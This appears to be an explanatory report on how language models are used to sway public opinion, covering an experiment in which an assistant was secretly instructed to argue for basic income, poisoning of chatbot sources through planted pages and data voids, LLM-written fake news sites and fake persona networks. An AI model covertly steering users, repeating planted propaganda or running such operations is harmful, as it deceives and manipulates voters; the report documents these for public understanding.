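People assigned to the stealth group were 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. This is lower than 60% partly because basic income sometimes came up without the assistant arguing that side. Out of every 100 people in the stealth group, then, about 51 heard the argument because of the instruction. If the instruction affected opinions only through these conversations, an average movement of 0.034 across all 100 means that those 51 moved by about 0.07 on average.

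Even among the people it reached, then, the stealth effect was about a fifth of the overt one.

### Few openings and brief mentions

The experiment points to two limits on quiet steering. One is that few conversations offer an opening. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and many other issues would offer fewer chances. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

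The other is that a passing remark persuades weakly. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. More remarks did not seem to increase the effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

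Timing probably also explains some of the gap. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately, whereas many of the stealth remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099, or 0.14 after the same adjustment for exposure, though this figure is less reliable because these people were not a random group. The researchers cancelled a later survey that would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted. If it faded as much as the effect in Lin and colleagues' American election experiment, where about a third remained after a month, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.12, which is still larger than 0.07 but much less than ten times as large.

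Users also partly noticed the stealth persuasion. Compared with the control group, they rated the assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher on bias, and they were 0.11 less willing to recommend it or to keep using it. A company that tried this could lose customers for a very small change in opinion. But it may lose few, since participants trusted the assistant about as much as the control group did and did not measurably use it less.

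### What a more determined company could do

Velez and colleagues point out that parts of their design made persuasion easier than usual. They tested one little-discussed issue, paid people to keep talking to the assistant and added prompts to talk about economics. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other parts of the experiment probably made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the experiment used only a system prompt, although post-training can make a model more persuasive. The assistant also had no instruction to favour biased sources when it discussed basic income. In the side experiment on social media, the model did have a hidden instruction to steer web searches towards favourable evidence, and the researchers paid participants to discuss the subject. The effect was about half that of the overt conversation,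 but had faded to almost nothing nine weeks later. Neither experiment shows how much the slanted searches contributed.

The shortage of openings also matters less when users bring up politics themselves, as people do when they ask Grok to settle an argument on X. An owner could then slant the answer without changing the subject. A company could also push answers to the left or right on every political subject, not just one policy. This would create far more opportunities, though Velez and colleagues note that it would also give outside auditors more to find. The threat of discovery most deters companies that want to look neutral to everyone. It did not stop Musk from saying publicly that Grok's answers needed fixing.

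## Planting claims in the sources chatbots use

People who don't control a chatbot can still try to influence its answers by planting material for it to absorb in training or retrieve in a search, a practice called LLM grooming. This is harder than editing a system prompt, because the material has to get past a training filter or a search engine and then compete with every other page on the subject.

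### From a web page to an answer

An operator first publishes the claim, usually on many pages and under several site names, so that it seems to have several sources and stays online if a host removes one copy. A crawler may then copy the pages into a collection of training text, or a search engine may add them to its index.

When a user asks a question, a chatbot with web search has to pick a few pages out of billions. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, use a common method. A program turns the question and each page into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the system picks the pages whose lists are most similar to the question's:

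similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

Here *q* is the list for the question and *d* the list for a page. A result near 1 means the question and the page are about the same thing, and a result near 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose someone asks whether the Pentagon runs 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia. A page claiming that it does might score 0.9, and an accurate article about Armenian public health might score 0.6. The formula measures how well a page matches the question, not whether it is true, so the false page ranks first. Commercial search engines also consider a site's reputation, but this helps only if a reputable site has covered the subject.

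Finally, the model writes an answer from the pages it found. The user reads a paragraph in the chatbot's own words, perhaps with a few links, and may never learn that the claim came from a propaganda site.

A chatbot can repeat a claim from its training text without searching the web. Such a claim takes longer to have an effect, because a developer has to collect the text, train a model and release it, but it lasts as long as people use that model, and web hosts cannot remove it. Live search can deliver a claim within a day, but a good correction can displace it just as fast. A hoax timed for an election therefore suits live search, while a government that has told the same story for decades can wait for training. Training text collected later will also contain rebuttals of any hoax that became famous.

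Some claims reach language models indirectly. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, points out that Wikipedia articles have cited sites in the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. A model can then pick up the network's claims from Wikipedia, which is much more trusted than the network's own sites.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an account on X posted two videos in which a man calling himself Zyon Lewis claimed that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate and a former teacher, had sexually assaulted him at school in 2012. The claim was false. The real Zyon Lewis, whom Talarico did teach, told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had been a great teacher who never behaved improperly. He thought someone had made the video using pictures from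 his Facebook account.

The videos drew more than 850,000 views within 24 hours, according to the threat intelligence company Alethea, cited in YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). The number of viewers was probably lower, since one person can watch a video several times. On 21 October, Graphika, a firm that tracks influence operations, concluded with high confidence that the videos came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for fake whistleblowers. Storm-1516 had made a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. Darren Linvill of Clemson University also attributed the videos to Storm-1516, partly because accounts that shared them had shared earlier Storm-1516 videos, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

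By the next morning the claim had reached chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several of them whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did the AI Overview above Google's search results, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The pages that the AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation, so a voter who checked them would not have learned that it came from a post on X.

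Given the question's wording, a bare "yes" would be literally accurate, because someone had accused Talarico. A useful answer would have added that the accusation came from a single X account and that no established news outlet had reported it. NewsGuard's test doesn't show how many voters asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning.

X suspended the account, but copies of the video were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks it may have benefited from them by accident.

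### Why new and obscure claims get through

The chatbots failed on a claim that was less than a day old, but they do much better on old ones. Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots on common election falsehoods such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. The chatbots consistently disputed these falsehoods, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Journalists have debunked those claims for years, so a search returns plenty of rebuttals.

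A topic without that coverage is called a data void. Researchers first used the term for search engines, which returned Kremlin propaganda on some subjects in the 2010s because they had little else to return. On 21 October, Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News for the Talarico accusation and found no matching reports from established outlets. Lead Stories and NewsGuard began to fill the void that same day by publishing their findings.

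Most voids of this kind close quickly as the news moves on. Others last because the subject, such as an invented laboratory in Armenia, is too minor for anyone to debunk. Many news organisations also widen these voids by blocking AI companies' crawlers to protect their copyright, while propaganda sites let the crawlers in. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that this further boosts propaganda in AI results.

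### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network had about 150 sites and 3.6 million articles by early 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It copies almost all of its content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that the network worked by deliberately targeting the material that chatbots retrieve "rather than by targeting human readers".

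Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a month later. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Much of the gap probably comes from the prompts. NewsGuard tests each false claim with several kinds of prompt. In its 2024 audit of Storm-1516's claims, described in Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, one prompt asked neutrally about the claim, another assumed it was true, and a third openly tried to get the chatbot to produce disinformation. A chatbot that obeys the third prompt has failed a safety test, but an ordinary person asking about the news would not send that prompt. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked plain yes-or-no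 questions and requested sources. They also criticise NewsGuard's 2025 report for withholding its full list of prompts and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

Their own 13 questions came in three kinds, and these produced very different numbers of links to Pravda.

| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
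| General claims that major media have debunked | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found only in Pravda stories | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions. The links appeared only where better sources were scarce, which fits the data-void explanation. The researchers add that an operator trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

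The second argument seems weaker than the first. An operator that publishes everything will fill any voids without having to find them, and copying takes little effort. Both explanations can also apply to the same answer, because a void explains why a chatbot repeats a planted page and grooming refers to the motive for planting it. The study does show that flooding the web failed to change answers on well-covered subjects, where a change would have been more alarming.

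Retrieved Pravda pages also seem to have caused few of the false answers in the study. Only four of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited Pravda, while Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 Pravda citations. Gemini may have invented the claims, learned them in training, or found them on other sites. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely because different chatbots made the same errors, but they did not test the other explanations.

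Most of the answers that cited Pravda did so critically, but they often didn't tell the user what it was. Of the 30 that cited it without endorsing the claim, one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

A published audit helps fill the gaps in reliable information that it exposed, so a fair comparison between audits would need new false claims each time. When a writer for UTS (2025), an Australian university, retried some of NewsGuard's prompts in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the claims as false and linked to fact-checkers. The writer called the test anecdotal.

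### Newer audits

The Pravda network has since grown to nearly 300 sites, and newer models still repeat some of the claims it spreads. In a 2026 test, NewsGuard asked Claude about a claim that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians dying every month while trying to cross the Tisza River into Hungary to avoid the draft. Claude repeated the claim, which 11 Pravda sites had amplified, according to Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes*. Ukrainian officials put the total at 70 deaths in four years across all the country's borders.

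The most detailed evidence of deliberate targeting concerns a different operation. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the EU and the US have both imposed sanctions on it. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an audit by the research group CASM, which took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked five companies' models about them in English, French and German. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports the results:

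- 16.6% of answers served the propaganda, either by endorsing a claim or by treating it as a legitimate part of the debate.
- 30.9% discussed the subject without disclosing that the source was under sanctions.
- 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

In one failure, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation as evidence for the false claim that processed human flesh was reaching Ukrainian army warehouses and shops.

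Carl Miller of CASM says the foundation's operators surrounded their documents with hundreds of small technical details that made models treat it as a real charity. This is good evidence that they intended to influence models, and better than any known for Pravda. It is weaker evidence that the details worked, because the audit did not test the same articles without them. All the prompts came from the foundation's own articles, on subjects that few reputable outlets would cover, so a lack of other sources could explain much of the result here too. The models tested also differed from those most people use. OpenAI said its model had been available only to developers and had since been retired, and Mistral said its finished product has safeguards that the raw model lacks.

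The three headline rates, 33%, 5% and 16.6%, come from different models, questions and definitions of failure, so they don't show that chatbots got better and then worse. None estimates how often an ordinary user encounters planted propaganda, which would require a sample of real users' questions.

### State media in many languages

Governments can supply text to language models without a secret network, because their official media are free, plentiful and open to crawlers. Waight and colleagues showed that Chinese state-scripted news can change a model's output. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than those in the original study. This shows that the newer models have memorised more of it, though a model that can complete a slogan does not necessarily promote the slogan's message in its answers.

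Li and colleagues searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training language models, and found 118 million articles from the state media of 136 countries. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but label them separately from outlets whose editorial line a government controls.

State media, both controlled and independent, made up only 0.19% of English-language pages in 2025. Of those pages, 93% came from controlled outlets, up from 39% in 2013. The last and sharpest part of the rise, from late 2024, came mainly from independent publishers blocking crawlers. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, which exaggerates the trend somewhat, because by then the list they used had reclassified American government broadcasters such as Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

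State media make up a far larger share of the collection's pages in smaller languages. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 7.8% of the Belarusian and 6.8% of the Khmer, mostly from controlled outlets. A high share isn't always a sign of propaganda, since the 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk comes entirely from independent broadcasters.

Li and colleagues tested how such material affects live answers by asking four models about 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. For example, a model asked about Crimea in Russian might draw only on Russian outlets, or on a mix of Russian and Ukrainian ones. When the models drew on a single country's media, their answers shifted towards that country's claim. Surprisingly, the answers diverged more when the models used countries' English-language outlets than when they used native-language ones. The English-language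 outlets address foreigners, so their content may be more slanted. The models may also give more weight to English text, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Combining the rival countries' media made answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed least with Wikipedia, the study's measure of accuracy. The four models were old by 2026, and real chatbots do not search only state media, so the effects in daily use should be smaller, except perhaps in languages with few other sources.

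Some developers try to keep this material out of their training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter out Russian state propaganda. One reason it gives is that Russian law suppresses views that differ from the state's on subjects such as gay rights, so even ordinary Russian web pages lean towards the state's position.

### Doing it openly

Companies already pay to influence chatbot answers, and much of this is legal. Generative engine optimisation adapts search engine optimisation, the older practice of adjusting web pages to rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimisers, who work mostly for brands, write new material for models to find. They also edit existing content on sites such as Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

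The same methods would suit a political campaign. Its staff could ask several chatbots the questions voters are likely to ask about their candidate, see which pages the answers rely on, and publish clear, well-sourced pages where the answers are wrong or lack detail. A candidate for county office would probably gain more from this than a candidate for president, because there is far less competing material about local candidates. Even an honest campaign would be filling a data void with its own version of events.

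A campaign that publishes pages under its own name is doing ordinary advocacy, but its staff manipulate readers if they praise it on Reddit while posing as unaffiliated voters. If a chatbot summarises the campaign's own pages without naming the campaign, readers don't learn the source of those claims either, even though the campaign disclosed it.

Miller worries that the optimisation firms, which have strong commercial backing, are quickly developing skills that hostile states could easily use. He does not accuse the firms of working for those states.

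## Producing false news sites, articles and posts

A site that spreads false claims needs a steady supply of articles, whether they are meant for chatbots or people. Producing them used to take a large staff. At the height of its 2016 campaign, the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm behind the Houston rallies, had 400 people producing almost 1,000 posts, memes and other items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

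A language model can now do most of the writing for a false news site. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network of about 70 such sites that published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites took different political sides in different places, so Anthropic concluded that LKM worked for whoever paid, though it could not confirm who the clients were. Much of this account depends on Anthropic's own reporting, because outsiders cannot see what users ask its model Claude to do.

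### From a client's message to a published article

People generally choose the message to be spread, rather than leaving that choice to the model. LKM's sites ran 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically took the Congolese government's side on mineral deals and on tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that a client had a stake in the conflict, but it found no evidence that a government directed the work. Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, but the 318 articles are less than 4% of the sites' total. The rest may have served other clients or made the sites look like working newsrooms.

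Filler of that kind was probably the main output of DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, describe its everyday articles as a backdrop for a few invented stories. Members of the US Congress repeated one of these, which claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. A model helped to choose the filler by scoring other outlets' articles for importance. The researchers know this because some of the scores appeared in the published text, including a 75 for a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency.

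Models save the most labour in drafting. LKM's operators had Claude write some articles from scratch and rewrite others by real journalists. Sometimes it gave the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. For example, a report on a new dam could be rewritten to praise the government on one site and accuse it of waste on another. Claude also added politics to stories that had none, and adapted stories for unrelated countries without their original context.

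People write one set of instructions for producing false news articles, and the model applies it to every story. For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites belonging to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the Talarico video. One article still contained a ten-point checklist in which the model reported how it had followed its instructions. It had been told to rewrite a source article in French, leave out any mention of other media, condemn Zelensky and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, speak well of Vladimir Putin, and emphasize France's economic problems if the source mentioned them. The source didn't, so the model criticized global economic systems instead. Similar instructions may have produced another article, which accused Macron's government of worsening the economy by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

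The researchers found leaked instructions or similar traces on 50 of the 84 sites. That count is approximate because they used a model to find the traces and did not check its accuracy against human readers. The full checklist comes from a single article, so the operators of the other sites may have used different instructions.

No AI company could have seen those orders if the operators ran the model themselves. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, concluded that the network was probably using its own machines to run versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 without safeguards. Icard and colleagues tested this by having several models rewrite the articles, since a model tends to change AI-written text less than human text. The results for the Llama models fit Recorded Future's conclusion, but so did the results for models from the French company Mistral, so the test does not show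 which family wrote the articles.

A clumsy translation can give an influence operation away. On the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, one article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans called their coalition of red, yellow and green parties the traffic-light coalition. OpenAI's models did not write that article, but the operators used ChatGPT for their social media comments and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

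Models also make language mistakes. Some of Storm-1516's French articles contained stray English words, as in "But may be que", which suggests that nobody proofread them.

Some operations also invent authors for their articles. LKM's sites used the names of journalists who did not exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who generated articles under the invented name "Dr Manuel Godsin". The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him there, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. The user sometimes entered edits and detailed feedback in Russian and attributed them to a manager, so people were still supervising the writing.

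An operator can also publish under the name of a real newspaper or broadcaster. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian use of this tactic against the West rose by 850% in a year.

Software can handle most of the publishing. LKM's operators registered their web addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025 and put all the sites on shared hosting. They had Claude return each article as a web page in a fixed format, with three or four links to other pages on the same site to raise its search ranking. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region.

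Finally, the articles need readers. Each LKM site had its own account on X, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts spread the links. Most of the articles still drew little visible response, and Anthropic put the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. A model can also write the promotional posts, but it can't supply followers. OpenAI reports that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. The tweets also differed in wording, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

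### State newsrooms, a lone operator and a borrowed think tank

Anthropic removed four accounts after concluding with high confidence that their users were supplying text to Russian state media, which already had the audience that LKM's sites lacked. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, which appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti. Another produced text in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's service in the region. A third, an employee of a state-owned outlet, prepared captions, headlines and voice-over scripts for live broadcasts, using material from newswires, the Defence Ministry and Russia's foreign intelligence service.

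In these newsrooms, Claude did a sub-editor's job and human editors ran the rest. With Claude, one employee could produce far more than before, but that does not mean the outlets gained any readers. Anthropic matched Claude's output to published text ranging from broadcast copy to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had Claude write pro-Russian material for the station Radio Lengo Songo and help manage its staff. The All Eyes On Wagner project reports that the Wagner group created the station in 2017. Claude wrote employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user also scored employees' articles and asked Claude which employees to keep. When Claude pointed out that the scores had a political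 weighting, the user gave the weighting a neutral name and carried on.

One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, automated almost the whole process of producing and posting false news. A program called "fake_news_3.py" prompted Claude for Bengali material in batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Other steps turned the text into audio and video. Because the news was invented, a second program could queue the videos on YouTube weeks in advance.

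The operator still chose which side the stories took and what tone they used. The stories supported the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and were meant for its rural supporters, many of whom could not read well. The operator wanted the stories to be "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to understand. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they reached a wider audience or that the party was involved.

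The operators of the Burke Institute, a false think tank, used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting its website, which they had filled largely with copied articles. Copying probably suited a false think tank better than generating text, because real scholarship already reads like the work of experts. The site also published an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia, and it claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts.

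In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt reports that at least three of the listed experts were current or former colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations, and that none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being its partner. Meta also found that the operators had tried to place fabricated research papers by nonexistent authors on genuine academic hosting sites. According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute "strongly rejects" the allegations as reported by *Le Monde*, but Brandt notes that its statement does not address UNICEF's denial.

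OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three. The operation's social media posts typically got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

### How a state's claim comes to look independent

Attribution laundering means passing a claim through other outlets until readers can no longer tell who started it. Anthropic caught an actor at an Iranian state body planning such work. The actor described the aim as "not to be the narrator, but the director".

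The simplest way to produce a false news site is to republish state media articles without disclosing their source. "Malaysia Pulse", a false news site that Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, republished articles from Chinese and Russian state media as independent Malaysian reporting. China's state broadcaster CGTN has apparently done the same with its own material. According to Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media*, a French government agency identified 13 such sites in 2026. The year before, the research firm Graphika had exposed 11 sites that posted AI-written summaries and translations of CGTN's articles in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. Their posting times matched CGTN's to the minute. Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* adds that four of the five Facebook pages it identified had a manager in China.

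Anyone could do this by hand, but a model makes it much cheaper to give a foreign broadcaster's text a local voice.

Operators can then arrange for several outlets to repeat the claim. The former Sputnik Moldova editor's stories passed through a chain of Russian and Moldovan outlets, which made them look independently confirmed. The stories included invented and defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. In one Russian state-media case, a user told Claude to delete its warnings that certain claims were unverified, so that rumours would read as fact.

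Repetition works because people are right to give more weight to a claim that several outlets have checked separately. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose too that any given outlet would report 90% of true claims of this kind and 10% of false ones, so that a report is nine times as likely if the claim is true. After *n* independent reports, the odds are:

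odds = (1/9) × 9ⁿ

One report brings the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. Three independent reports bring them to 81 to 1, or about 99%. But if the second and third outlets only copied the first, they add no evidence, so the chance should stay at 50%. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports will wrongly put it at about 99%.

An operator gains even more if a respected outlet carries the claim. Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed* (2026) describes an investigation of the Godsin articles by the group Code for Africa. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, had published some of the articles itself and has since removed them. Code for Africa confirmed 42 articles, which appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries. More than half of these appearances were on sites associated with Independent Media, a large South African publisher. Microsoft's news portal MSN republished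 at least nine of the articles from those sites.

Several of the articles closely followed reports by African Initiative, a Russian state-funded news agency in Moscow. In September 2024, for example, the agency accused a US-linked security company of destabilising the Central African Republic, and within days two Independent Media outlets ran a Godsin article making similar claims. The timing alone proves little, since commentators often follow the news, but Godsin is fictitious, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

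In September 2025, Independent Media's website published a Godsin article accusing a British charity of shaping protests in South Africa. Two weeks later the same text appeared on the Strategic Culture Foundation's website. The US government has sanctioned the foundation and says it is linked to the Russian state. The foundation's readers could take the article for an African view that happened to agree with Moscow's.

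Corrections do not reach every place a story spreads. Another Godsin article said that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. Independent Media retracted it after eight days, but a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers and a Nigerian forum with 3.3 million members also spread the story.

Editors could have stopped much of this by calling the University of Oslo, which does not teach the subject in which Godsin supposedly took a master's degree. But some of them may not have been fooled. Thirteen of the 27 websites had already come up in investigations of foreign influence, and a South African site that removed its Godsin article promised tighter control over "paid content".

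### How good the articles are

The first experiment to compare machine-written propaganda with propaganda from real campaigns took place in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT became well known. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 write three articles on each subject, then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall.

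| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without the two of 18 that failed to make the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from instructions in better English | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The most persuasive of three GPT-3 articles on each subject, from the better instructions | 52.7% |

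With a little human help, GPT-3 therefore matched the propagandists. The last row overstates how well it did, because the researchers used the survey results to pick each winner. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best or pay to test them, and some of the winners probably won by luck. The original articles were also a weak comparison, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy.

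Newer models write better than GPT-3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which AI-written text was as convincing as text by human experts. However, researchers pay people to read the text in such experiments, so the results are weak evidence of what difference a model makes to a working propaganda site.

DC Weekly switched to a language model on or about 20 September 2023, so Wack and colleagues could compare its output before and after. They collected 22,889 of its articles from April to November of that year, or about 94 a day. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. They left out a slow spell just before the switch, which would have inflated the figure. They could not rule out that other changes at the site, such as new staff or more money, contributed to the increase.

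DC Weekly's output probably rose so much because a language model let the site use more sources. Before the switch, it copied articles almost word for word, which already took very little work but was only possible with articles that had the right slant. It relied largely on The Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site, and on the Russian state outlet RT. With a model, it could also take stories from Fox News or Russian-language state media and rewrite them with the slant it wanted.

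Wack and colleagues also report that the site's range of topics grew. Their measure is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of an article that concerns topic *i*. An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and one that spreads evenly over many topics scores high. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The researchers calculated entropy for each article and then averaged the scores, so the rise shows that individual articles mixed more topics. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics.

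Researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after DC Weekly began using a language model. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles came from other outlets, so the study compared the model's articles with the work of professional partisan writers, not with writing by the people who ran DC Weekly.

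Machine-written propaganda can still be poor by the standards of journalism. In the Storm-1516 articles that Icard and colleagues collected, 11% of sentences contained a quotation, compared with 32% in mainstream French articles on similar subjects. About a tenth of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the mainstream press. The comparison cannot separate the model's effect from that of the propagandists, who might have quoted few people anyway. They used a checklist to instruct the model not to mention other media, so at least some of the missing sources were probably their choice.

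## Running crowds of fake people

To attract readers, operators of false news sites often create fake accounts that share the articles and comment on them. Such accounts can also influence people without any article. If dozens of apparent strangers complain about the same minister, a reader may conclude that the public has turned against the minister, even if no single complaint was convincing.

### Why apparent agreement persuades

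Agreement among strangers persuades for the same reason as repetition across news outlets, because each voice looks like separate evidence. The combined judgement of a crowd can even beat an expert's, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that this depends on the members judging independently. A standard formula in statistics shows how much a crowd loses otherwise. If *n* people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

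*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If 50 people's errors are uncorrelated, their opinions count as 50 independent opinions. If the correlation is 0.2, they count as 50/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or fewer than five. Fifty accounts run by one operator count as one at most. Fake accounts also make agreement among real people weaker evidence, because people who pick up an opinion from them make the same errors as one another.

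People also want to fit in. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same plainly wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time, but far less often if one actor disagreed with the others. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) cites many later studies in which groups influenced people more than a single person did. Fake crowds may have less influence than these studies suggest, though, because an open forum usually contains somebody who disagrees.

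### What a language model adds

Operators used to choose between cheap bots that repeated the same slogans and paid staff who could hold a conversation but were slow and expensive. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual tactics of such campaigns, which include posting at the same moment, flooding a hashtag and sharing one another's posts to make them look popular. Investigators can often spot these patterns because independent people rarely behave so alike.

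One operator can use a language model to run many accounts that each write differently and reply to what others have said. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. The service kept a structured record of each persona's traits, the themes it promoted and its past interactions, according to The Hacker News (2025). This kept each persona consistent from week to week. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore real users' posts, and wrote the comments in the persona's voice and language.

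Deciding when each persona posts matters as much as writing the posts. Suppose a client wants support for a new dam. A persona posing as an engineer might answer a question about floods, one posing as a shopkeeper might wait until somebody complains about power cuts, and a third might stay silent that day. A reader would see two people with different reasons for wanting the dam, whereas an account that praised it under every post would look like an advertisement.

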